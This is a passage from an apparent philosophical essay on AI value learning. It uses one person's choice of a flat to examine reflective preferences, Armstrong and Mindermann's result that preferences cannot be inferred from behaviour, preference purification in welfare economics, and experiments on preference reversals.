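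The direct translator and the human simulator are easy to tell apart in the vault because the diamond's location doesn't depend on what anyone says about it. Suppose instead that the question is whether Ana wants the side-street flat, and that what she wants is what she would say after reflection.

The human simulator and the direct translator still give different answers in the case of the damp. Ana has seen fresh paint, so the human simulator predicts that she would say she wants the flat. The system has information about the damp under the paint, so a direct translator reports that she doesn't want the flat, because she would refuse it if she knew. But the translator also has to simulate a person to reach this answer. It simulates Ana as she would be if she knew about the damp, while the human simulator simulates her as someone who has seen only the paint.

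It is harder to say what the translator should do when no hidden fact separates the two Anas, as when they differ only in mood. Neither of the answers she gives in different moods is her reflective one until somebody specifies the conditions for reflection. In the vault example, the difficulty was getting knowledge out of the system, but here there may be no further knowledge to extract.

The assistant's report of what Ana would say after reflection may also help to make itself true. Suppose the assistant tells her that she would be happy with the flat once she had thought about it. She trusts it, moves in, takes up the piano because the street is quiet, and a year later approves of the flat after careful thought. If it had told her the opposite, she would have rented somewhere sunny, grown tomatoes on the balcony, and been glad a year later that she turned the quiet flat down. Either report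 would have been accurate, so an honest assistant could give either one. In the diamond case, only one of two opposite reports can be true.

A defender of the view can reply that the right answer is what Ana would say if she reflected without hearing any report. This restores independence in principle, and it rightly stops an assistant from taking credit for a want that it created. But it is difficult to apply, because reflection consists mostly of influences. Ana reflects by viewing flats, talking to her sister and reading about sleep, and without these she would have very little to think with. So the definition has to say which influences count as part of reflection and which as interference. Christiano and colleagues recognise a related problem, subtle manipulation, and suggest comparing what a person would conclude across many similar possible worlds.

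### Different conditions, different answers

Giving people more information isn't always neutral, because they take it in one piece at a time, and the same pieces in a different order can lead them to want different things. Suppose Ana could spend a week in a friend's sunny flat on a loud square, read a book about sleep, and talk to somebody who has lived on the side street for years. She could do these things in six orders. If she sleeps badly at her friend's and then reads the book, it may frighten her into choosing quiet. If she reads the book first, she may take earplugs, sleep well and come to love the morning sun.

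If all six orders led to the same flat, nobody would need to choose between them. But if four led to the quiet flat and two to the sunny one, somebody would need a rule for choosing, and the facts about flats and sleep don't include one. Those facts also don't settle whether it is better to choose a home when calm or when enthusiastic.

Ana might choose the rule herself. Perhaps she trusts her morning self about money and her evening self about where to live. Letting her choose respects her, but she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about light. She might also choose a rule, see that it would have her give up something she loves, and reasonably conclude that the rule was wrong. If her first choice of rule settles the matter, that choice is the only thing she can't be mistaken about.

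Using the rule Ana would choose after reflection is no better, because that reflection would itself need a rule. Approval after the event is also too easy to get, since a hypnotist who gave her a passion for basements could also make her grateful for the hypnosis.

The best reply is to accept partial agreement. Ana's reflective answers may vary with the order of her reading, but no reasonable way of reflecting leads her to choose damp walls. A checker could then mark the assistant wrong for recommending a damp flat and decline to mark its choice between sun and quiet. Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where extrapolated wishes agree has much the same effect. This seems the most defensible form of the view, but it gives up the claim that reflection always yields one answer. Somebody must also decide which ways of reflecting are reasonable. Hypnosis is easy to exclude, but a persuasive novel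 or a month in a very comfortable flat is harder to classify.

### Whether one person could compare the lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach used in ideal-adviser theories is unworkable, though he later defended the reason for idealising. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like, and a description may not be enough, since some things can be learned only through experience. She could instead live the lives one after another. But someone who remembers forty years in a quiet village doesn't experience a city flat as a newcomer would, so she would learn what it is like for her, not what it would be like for Ana. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge every life differently from inside each one, and somebody must then combine the judgments. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis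 that the limits these theories remove help to shape how people value things.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also raises a problem about authority. Norlin (1995), in a review that carries her paper's full title, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains it using the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel what the friends feel to understand how much this hurts them. If the woman herself lacks that empathy, it is unclear why she should care what such an adviser recommends. Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would remain to prefer one.

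Norlin answers that Rosati shows how puzzling such an adviser would be but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require all the information there is. A theory could instead be about what Ana would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Murphy similarly allows that a more modest requirement might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. On the question of authority, Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are already among her motives, so an adviser who starts from her motives can take those ideals into account.

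An adviser with limited information is more plausible, but someone has to set the limit. Loeb (1995) considers limiting the information to the science of the person's own day, but objects that what is good for her would then depend implausibly on when she lived. For choosing a flat, an adviser with limited information is probably good enough, because Ana can spend a month in each of two flats without becoming a different person, and she can learn about damp, noise and rent in an afternoon.

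Even the modest version can fail if the choice changes the preferences used to judge it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by Bykvist, describes someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Choosing a flat can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a year in the quiet flat would make Ana long for company and a year in the flat on the square would make her long for silence, each future Ana would recommend the other flat. Both would be well informed, and each would have lived in the flat she advised against.

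### Errors along the chain

In the chain of delegates, a small mistake at one step affects everyone after it. Suppose Ana hands over once a day and each handover has a 99.9% chance of going well. If nobody ever corrects a mistake, the chance that the chain is still on course is about 69% after one year (0.999^365) and about 3% after ten. If a chain that has gone wrong instead has a 1% chance of recovering on any given day, it will be on course about 91% of the time in the long run (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001)). The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether later delegates can recognise earlier mistakes, which they may not be able to do if a mistake changed the values they would use to recognise it.

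Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as reasonable and essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope they have of reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". An AI that follows the chain also helps them get the tomorrow they prefer, and they can still be as cautious about changing as before. Christiano and colleagues argue that the question of whether this process leads somewhere good would arise without AI too, and they don't claim that it clearly does. They see no real hope of a solution if our future selves, with all the tools they could build and many generations to learn, still can't work out what to do.

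This is a persuasive defence of relying on future people, but a less persuasive account of what Ana wants now. In thirty years Ana will have her own opinion of the side-street flat, but in ordinary life nobody thinks that opinion settles what she wanted when the assistant found it. By then she might love dark rooms because her eyes have become sensitive to light.

It is also unclear what would count as an error in the chain. If what Ana wants is by definition whatever the last delegate would approve of, the last delegate can't be wrong about it, just as Enoch's watch can't be wrong if the time is whatever the watch reads. We need some other standard to say that the chain has gone wrong. The obvious one is what Ana cares about today, but today's Ana has a say only in the first handover. She might well object if she could see that the chain ends with somebody who thinks sunlight is vulgar,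 but the definition gives her no way to do so.

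## The view that the facts leave the answer open until an assumption is added

Suppose Ana tells the assistant that she wants to save money and then rents the most expensive flat on her list. Her sister thinks Ana does want to save but was swayed by the photographs in the listing. The letting agent thinks she wanted a nice flat all along and likes to talk about saving. Each combines a guess about what Ana wants with a guess about how well she pursues it, and they can disagree about both while agreeing about everything she did.

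Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching Ana can show which of her choices were mistakes. Someone has to add a premise, which they call a normative assumption, about what counts as a mistake or as a sensible aim. This matters to anyone who counts some of her choices as mistakes, whether they see a mistake as noise around a hidden want or as a departure from what she would choose on reflection.

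### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from her actions. They describe the person by two components. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants, and her planner, p, is everything that turns those wants into actions, including her reasoning, forgetfulness and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. In symbols, p(R) = π.

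They then make the observer's task as easy as they can by supposing that he knows π perfectly. He can already predict what Ana would do at any viewing, so watching her for another year would teach him nothing. He only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π, so any reward function can be made to fit the behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever R is. For example, Ana could want to live in a lighthouse, and a planner that makes her rent the expensive flat whatever she wants would fit everything she does.

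That planner is silly, but more ordinary accounts of Ana run into the same difficulty. Here are three:

- She wanted the dear flat and got it.
- She wanted the cheap flat, but the photographs swayed her.
- She wanted the worst flat on the list, and she plans so perversely that she ends up with whatever she wants least.

Suppose we test these accounts by showing Ana the same flats without photographs, and she picks the cheap one. Her sister will say that this proves her own account right, but the agent can answer that Ana likes living in a place she has seen looking its best, and goes by price only when she hasn't seen any of the flats. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward functions score an action in a situation, so renting the expensive flat after seeing photographs can score differently from renting it without seeing them. The perverse account also fits this result if we reverse all the agent's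 scores. Ana's remark about saving is one more piece of behaviour, which each account can explain as a sincere aim, something she likes to say, or a perverse person's way of announcing the opposite of what she wants.

This weakens one argument for treating wants as hidden facts, which is that people who know Ana well can predict what she will do. If her sister correctly predicts that Ana will be looking for somewhere brighter by October, that shows her sister knows how Ana behaves. All three accounts make the same prediction once we fill them in to fit π.

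The three accounts lead to very different help, though. When Ana's lease ends, an assistant that accepts the agent's account will look for another expensive flat with good photographs. One that accepts her sister's account will show her the rents first and leave out the pictures, and one that accepts the perverse account will look for a damp basement.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the gap between the best score the assistant could have got for Ana and the score it did get, judged by her real reward function. They borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Write Reg(a, R) for the regret of a way of acting, a, when the real reward function is R. Then, for any a that the assistant might choose,

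max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ × (max over all a′ and R of Reg(a′, R))

So whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. The simplest case has two flats and scores between −1 and 1. The maximum regret is 2, which comes from choosing a flat that scores −1 when the other scores 1. Suppose the assistant picks the first flat with probability q. Its expected regret is 2q if the first flat scores −1 and the second scores 1, and 2(1 − q) if the scores are reversed. At least one of these is 1 or more, so tossing a coin gives the lowest worst-case regret. Watching Ana doesn't rule out the bad case, because every reward function R fits her behaviour.

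Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Multiplying all of Ana's scores by ten changes none of her preferences, so nobody needs to know which scale is right. If an observer can't tell whether she chose a street for its quiet or for its bakery, he can watch her choose among other streets. The ambiguity about planners is worse because it can remain even after he has seen her choose in every possible situation.

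### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often face data that fit endlessly many theories, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler theories doesn't rule out the perverse Ana. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the thing in question.

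They construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy and explain nothing about it, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces π whatever the reward function is | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does |
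| Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and does it for that reason |

All three are about as simple as an explanation of Ana can be. If a pair fits Ana, running its planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for the pair plus one short instruction is also a program for π. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Suppose that program is a million bits long and the instruction takes 100 bits. Every pair that fits Ana then needs at least 999,900 bits. A degenerate pair consists of π plus a few short instructions, so it might need 1,000,200 bits, which is at most 300 more than any other pair that fits her.

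A sensible account of Ana is probably more complex than a degenerate one, because it has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was, and that information isn't in her behaviour. If so, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate accounts, which nobody believes.

Even if somebody finds the sensible pair, another pair fits everything Ana does but implies that she wants the exact opposite of what she actually wants. In this pair, every score in R has its sign reversed, and the planner, −p, reverses the scores back before using them. In symbols, −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The new pair needs only a few more bits, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two.

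Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that any R fits any π, and they do the same for the regret bound. They also prove that the degenerate and reversed pairs are simple, but only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as picking the highest score or reversing a sign take short programs. They need this condition because complexity depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ana has the code "0" and every other account is enormously long. How to define a reasonable language is an old open problem, although a language designed to give the desired answer is hard to take seriously as a counterexample.

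The claim that sensible accounts are complex is a conjecture. They can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their arguments for it are qualitative. One is that an account of someone's biases has to include the size of each bias as well as its name. Another is that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple rule for separating people's aims from their errors. They describe this last point as indicative, not as proof.

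The best argument for this view is that people disagree about what counts as an error. Its proponents cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some people in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument. If reasonable observers can interpret the same behaviour (π) differently, then whoever picks one interpretation adds an assumption that π doesn't contain.

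People have suggested other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, according to a proof that Armstrong and Mindermann sketch. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex does exclude the three pairs in the table. But it still allows a description of Ana as a creature of habit from Monday to Wednesday and, for the rest of the week, as a person who wants exactly what she does.

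### Looking inside her head

Strictly, these results are about what an observer can infer from behaviour. They don't show that there is no fact about what Ana wants, because two people could behave identically and have different things going on inside them. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He has been betting as though he does. Alice decides to stay in, which she might do to win money or, if she is attracted to Bob, to flatter him by losing.

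Either Alice wants the money and worked out from the cards that she would probably win, or she wants Bob and judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. She stays in either way. But if Alice were a program we could read, we would see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when that chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in when it is low.

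This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of her chance of winning, and brain activity doesn't come labelled with what it represents. Suppose a scanner finds a signal in Ana's brain that rises when she looks at the expensive flat. The agent calls the signal desire, but someone defending the perverse account can call it dread and add that Ana is drawn to whatever she dreads. The natural reply is that the signal goes with smiling, asking for a second viewing and signing the lease, and that a state that produces this behaviour is a desire. That is a good reply, but it relies on a claim about what desires are, which doesn't come from the scan.

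Brain data could be more useful on the question of the photographs. It might show that Ana stopped thinking about the rent altogether while she looked at them, which would be strong evidence that they changed her choice. It wouldn't show that the change was a mistake, because attention to one thing usually takes attention away from something else. A list of rents might make her ignore light just as completely.

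Her own reports help in a similar way. If she says in November that she wishes she had taken the cheap flat, most people would side with her sister. They would be assuming that she is sincere and that she can judge the choice better while paying the rent than she could when she saw the pictures. Both assumptions are plausible, but no one has observed that either is true.

Natural selection has presumably given people a taste for food, warmth and safety, so evolution might seem to offer independent evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann object to a related idea, treating apparent biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult to do. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false.

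### Learning the assumption from other people

Nobody who knows Ana thinks that she hates every flat she rents. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people agree on this when the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They answer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will determine the rest. One promising attempt they cite starts by assuming a person is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts the planner to fit her systematic errors.

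An assistant could also learn the assumption from people. A developer might give a thousand people short accounts of someone renting a flat and ask them to mark which choices were mistakes. Learning to identify mistakes from these labelled examples would be an ordinary learning problem. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the data now include people's judgments about errors as well as the behaviour itself.

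This seems to be the best practical reply, and it would almost certainly rule out the perverse Ana. But the assistant learns only what people call a mistake. To infer what Ana wants, somebody must assume that those people are right and decide whose judgment counts when they disagree. Perhaps 60% of them would say that the photographs led her astray, but a majority of strangers doesn't seem able to settle what she wanted.

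The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis would have objected to the idea that anyone needs to add an assumption. Both wrote papers called "Radical Interpretation", in 1973 and 1974, about how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, wants and meanings from scratch. According to Davidson, the interpreter has no grounds for saying that a person has beliefs or wants unless she comes out as mostly consistent and mostly right about plain matters. Philosophers call this requirement the principle of charity. It means the interpreter can't first discover what she believes and wants and then check whether she is reasonable.

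Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires the interpreter assigns must make Karl's behaviour reasonable, and they must make sense for someone with his history. On this approach, called interpretationism, the perverse account of Ana rests on a mistake about what wanting is. Similarly, a letter from her landlord is a demand for rent because it is in English, even though a sufficiently contrived codebook could give it any meaning.

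Interpretationism gives a convincing reason to reject all three degenerate pairs. It is less clear that it gives a reason to choose between the accounts of Ana's sister and the letting agent. Both accounts make Ana mostly reasonable, though her sister's makes her a little suggestible and the agent's makes her a little insincere about money. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should attribute few faults, but the principle doesn't rank suggestibility against insincerity. Lewis's answer to this kind of worry was that a proof that all the known constraints allow two perfect solutions would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He presented this as a credo, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence for it in a case like Ana's.

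It makes little difference to someone checking the assistant's work whether the premise is part of the meaning of "want" or an addition to the facts. Either way, the checker has to write down whether photographs excuse a choice before marking the assistant's answer.

### When the list changes what she picks

Wants that vary with the situation aren't always a problem. Suppose Ana wants quiet from Monday to Thursday and some life in the street at weekends. Her choices depend on the day, but a checker can state her want completely, and a flat above a bar that opens only on Fridays and Saturdays might suit her perfectly. The day matters because it changes what she gets, since to her a quiet street on a Tuesday is different from one on a Saturday.

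Suppose the assistant shows her three flats, A, B and C. She picks A when it sends a list with the rents in large type, and B when it sends a page of photographs. She picks either of them over C in both formats. The flats and their rents are the same each time. Thoma (2020), discussing the economist Robert Sugden, describes the troublesome cases as those where the change of context doesn't intuitively seem relevant to the choice. That intuition is a modest normative assumption, although nearly everyone would share it here.

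The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule for such cases in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). Roughly, x beats y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Ana never chooses C when A or B is available, so both beat C. She chooses B over A from the photographs and A over B from the rents, so neither beats the other. The rule therefore puts C last but does not rank A and B.

This rule is appealing because it needs no theory of Ana's planner. As *Behavioral Welfare Economics* explains, it respects choice directly and avoids assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. Under weak assumptions, it also never ranks options in a circle. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, Ana could choose none of them when offered all three, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. But she has to choose something. Finally, no rule can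 rank more pairs of options without overruling a choice. Ranking A above B, for example, would overrule what Ana did with the photographs.

The word "never" makes the rule strict. If Ana chooses A over C 199 times and clicks on C once when she is tired, A no longer beats C. Watching Ana more often makes such exceptions more likely, so the rule will probably rank fewer pairs of options. Models of noisy choice would treat the click on C as a slip, but they have to assume that Ana has a preference it departs from.

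Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe two ways Bernheim and Rangel suggest dealing with the gaps. One is for whoever applies the rule to accept the remaining ambiguity. The other is to discard "suspect" situations, in which something impairs a person's ability to take in, process or act on information. If the checker discards the page of photographs because it distracts people from the rent, A beats B. If he discards the list of rents because it distracts people from the light, B beats A. Ana's choices are the same in both cases, so the ranking comes from his decision about whether the photographs or the rents impaired her.

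The rule also depends on an earlier decision about what counts as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects a person chooses from the "ancillary conditions" in which she chooses them, and whoever applies the rule decides which is which. Treating the day of the week as an ancillary condition would make Ana's preference for quiet on Tuesdays and company on Saturdays look inconsistent, and the rule would not rank quiet and lively flats.

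### Whether a consistent chooser is hidden inside

Many economists want to conclude more than Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows. They treat choices that vary with irrelevant features as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification.

One of their examples is a 2013 model by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which people give too much weight to whatever stands out. Suppose flat A scores 3 for savings and 1 for light, flat B scores 1 and 2.5, and flat C scores 1 and 0.5. If Ana gives savings and light equal weight, A gets 4, B gets 3.5 and C gets 1.5, so she picks A. If the photographs double the weight of light, A gets 5, B gets 6 and C gets 2, so she picks B. These choices fit two explanations. If equal weights are her true ones, she really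 prefers A and the photographs distorted her judgment. If her true weight on light is the doubled one, she really prefers B and the list of rents halved that weight. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with the weights as the reward function and the distortion as the planner.

Infante and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments, but they are inconsistent. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting a psychological model of how people misjudge probabilities and overweight losses, then setting those distortions to zero and following the preferences that remain. This gives the doctor a definite answer, but it assumes that expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds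 up the results, is the right standard for the patient's choices.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser, the "inner rational agent", trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason to think that such an agent exists. They first describe an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. They ask whether he too would take the cake just because it was at the front.

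SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula weighed these against each other, he could calculate the answer, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. If sound reasoning leaves the matter open, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So a choice that changes with the display need not contain a mistake that could be removed. A defender of purification could insist that a truly rational person always has a complete ranking. But SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, and a ranking made up by an imaginary person could hardly have been latent in Joe already.

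Some people buy the same electricity from a supplier that charges them more, and Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call this an error. The case is clear because the suppliers can be ranked by price, whatever anybody feels. There is no such ranking for Ana's choice between savings and light.

Hausman replied that he needed no inner agent to find a mistake in Joe's case. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) report his argument in *‘On the Econ within’*. Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and he deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that health matters more to Joe himself than sweets do. Hausman also found their criticisms unclear or unconvincing, except for two familiar points, that true preferences are hard to discover and that policies based on them may not respect people's autonomy.

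Infante and colleagues reply that their point is more basic. They see no general reason to expect stable latent preferences to exist. They compare Joe in front of the cake with Joe in front of the mirror, where he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the counter with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted not bringing more. Asking him which version is his true self doesn't help much, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

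Regret can be stronger evidence than this suggests. If Ana wishes she had chosen A whenever she pays the rent, and still wishes it when she sees the photographs of B again, her regret isn't limited to one context. The assistant could test this directly by giving her a single list that shows both the photographs and the rents large. If she picks A from that list, most people would count it as better evidence than her choice from either of the other lists, because she had more in view. They would still be assuming that it is better to choose with more in view, but few people would reject that assumption. If she goes back and forth on the combined list too, she may have no settled preference.

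Other writers have tried to keep purification without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that critics of purification have in mind procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, and that defenders can appeal instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. This defence doesn't require a flawless reasoner inside Ana. But she would be consistent if she always preferred A or always preferred B, so a demand for consistency doesn't by itself show which preference to correct.

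*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and traces the disagreement to a choice between two axioms. One is that what is best for a person doesn't depend on the context. The other is consumer sovereignty, the idea that her own choices should determine what is best for her. An economist can accept both as long as Ana chooses consistently, but he has to give one up once she picks A from one list and B from the other.

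### Doing without true values

Some alignment researchers accept that there may be no single right interpretation of what a person wants, and ask what an AI system should aim at instead. Charlie Steiner takes up this question in his series of posts "Reducing Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to maximise it. In one of Steiner's examples, trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring out of a pool, and the dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainers plainly want a clean pool, so it is easy to see what the measure missed.

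The usual worry about AI is that people have a true set of values, a machine learns a slightly different set, and maximising the wrong set leads to disaster. In his closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that there is no true set. People are physical systems, and inferring preferences from a physical system requires choosing a way to model it. Several models can fit the same person, and he thinks they can all be acceptable, so he doesn't treat them as rival guesses about one hidden truth.

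One model of Ana might describe her as a saver with a weakness for pictures, while another describes her as someone who loves light and feels guilty about money. On Steiner's approach, an assistant can't fail by departing from her true values, but it can fail in other ways. It can do something bad according to every acceptable model, such as renting her a damp basement. It can model her in a way she would object to, or settle a conflict between models in a way she dislikes. A very powerful system could also push the world into a state so strange that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner doubts that any wonderful future lies among the states where the models all disagree, so he wants AI systems to be cautious about going there. A commenter objected that the future is always different from the past, especially if AI systems are supposed to invent new technologies,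 so sometimes every option is unfamiliar.

Models of a person can disagree about much of what she wants and still agree that some outcomes are terrible for her. This also answers the objection that the view undermines itself. According to this objection, if there is no fact about what people want, there is no fact about whether an AI system is aligned with them, and so nothing to worry about.

Steiner proposes that the system choose among models by learning how people want to be modelled. He admits that this is self-referential, because the system needs a model of people to find out how they want to be modelled, but he thinks this is acceptable. Ana's case suggests that the assistant's starting model may decide the result. If she tells the assistant to treat her as somebody who wants to save, an assistant that already sees her as a saver will take this as sincere, while one that sees her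 as somebody who loves light and feels guilty about it will attribute the request to guilt. Either way, the assistant keeps its model. Steiner might accept this, since he hopes only to land somewhere within the "fuzzy blob of values" that one can reasonably attribute to people. He says that how to elicit these higher-order preferences, and how to turn them into changes in the system, are still unsolved problems.

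Steiner credits Stuart Armstrong with most of these ideas, including that when preferences are underdefined, people can pick something that seems good to them. He is less interested than Armstrong in using current tools to build rough models of people. The commenter who raised the point about unfamiliar options suggested that Armstrong also differs in thinking the process has to end in a utility function (a single consistent scale of value), because a system that maximises one has no reason to change its own goals.

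Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, set out a related programme in 2020 called "learning normativity". He wanted AI systems to learn norms the way people learn a language. Every speaker makes mistakes and nobody can state all the rules, so no single sentence or correction is beyond doubt, but children still learn to tell better English from worse. Demski proposed that a system should treat all feedback in the same way, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback. Ana might rate a flat five stars and later tell the assistant to ignore ratings she gives on the day of a viewing. Later still, she might say she was too hard on her first impressions. The assistant would learn from each remark without treating any as final.

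This is an attractive way to handle a person who keeps revising her view of her own mistakes, but it still needs an assumption. A system that may reinterpret every piece of feedback can make it fit any conclusion unless the system starts with some expectations. If the assistant starts by expecting that regret usually points to a mistake and that people rarely seek out damp, it will probably reach a reading of Ana that her sister would recognise. Without such expectations, it has no reason to prefer that reading to the perverse one.

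## The view that many wants do not exist until the question is asked

Suppose the assistant asks Ana how much sun she needs, and she says at least four hours a day. She had never thought about light until the assistant mentioned it. She may have looked out of the window, remembered a gloomy kitchen and named a number that sounded reasonable. Anyone who interprets her answer, by any method, assumes that she already had a view to express, and she may not have had one.

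The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a want only when they are asked about it. A want might exist before the question, like a body temperature, which people report with some error, or the multiplication table, which they simply know. Or people might produce the want by answering, like the baseball umpire who said of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic borrows the umpire from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, and thinks that two decades of experiments support his claim.

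Slovic makes this claim about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and homes. It doesn't imply that Ana has to invent her dislike of damp.

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when Ana puts it together from whatever the question brings to mind. It may draw on things she cares about, such as the memory of that kitchen. A non-attitude, by contrast, is an answer from someone who has no view and replies to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. According to research summarised by Simon (2008), people also change their preferences while deciding, so Ana's four hours might become two by the end of the conversation.

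If this view is right about light, the check on the assistant fails on both determinacy and independence. There is extensive evidence that people construct wants when asked, but much of it would look the same if they had definite wants and reported them badly.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known experiments use gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet paid $3.95 (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1) and the long shot paid $3.94.

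In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If choices and prices express the same want, students should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting the higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

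Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't come down far enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. Slovic reports a later test of a related explanation, that a question about money draws attention to amounts of money. When the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

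The students in the first experiment only imagined the bets, so some of them may have been careless. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They saw everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Eleven of them still made the predicted reversal at least once.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could explain their results. Suppose each student has one true favourite in each pair but sometimes reports the wrong one, perhaps more often when pricing than when choosing. Let p be the chance that the true favourite is the safe bet. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p), which can't be more than 0.25. The three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The closest possible fit is p = 0.5, which should make the two kinds of reversal equally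 common. In the first experiment, 42.5% of answers combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and only 3.1% did the opposite.

That rules out a single hidden ranking with random errors. But people might still have a ranking that they express when they choose and distort when they set prices. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for this in 1990. Most reversals came from people who asked more for the long shot than an amount of cash they would choose over it.

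What people appear to want can depend on how they are asked. In a study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others were shown the same two programmes with one figure missing and asked to fill it in so that the two were equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. The answers don't show whether choosing or filling in the figure distorts what people want, so calling either one the true measure adds a normative assumption.

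After the third experiment, the experimenter interviewed 11 students and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency in their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when he showed them that he could use their answers to take their points repeatedly without their ever playing a bet. Two refused and insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who gave way may have discovered which bet they preferred, or picked one to end the argument.

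*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports that customers of a Las Vegas casino made the same reversals as students. In one typical pair of bets, 87% of the customers who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the long shot.

### Answers that change from one survey to the next

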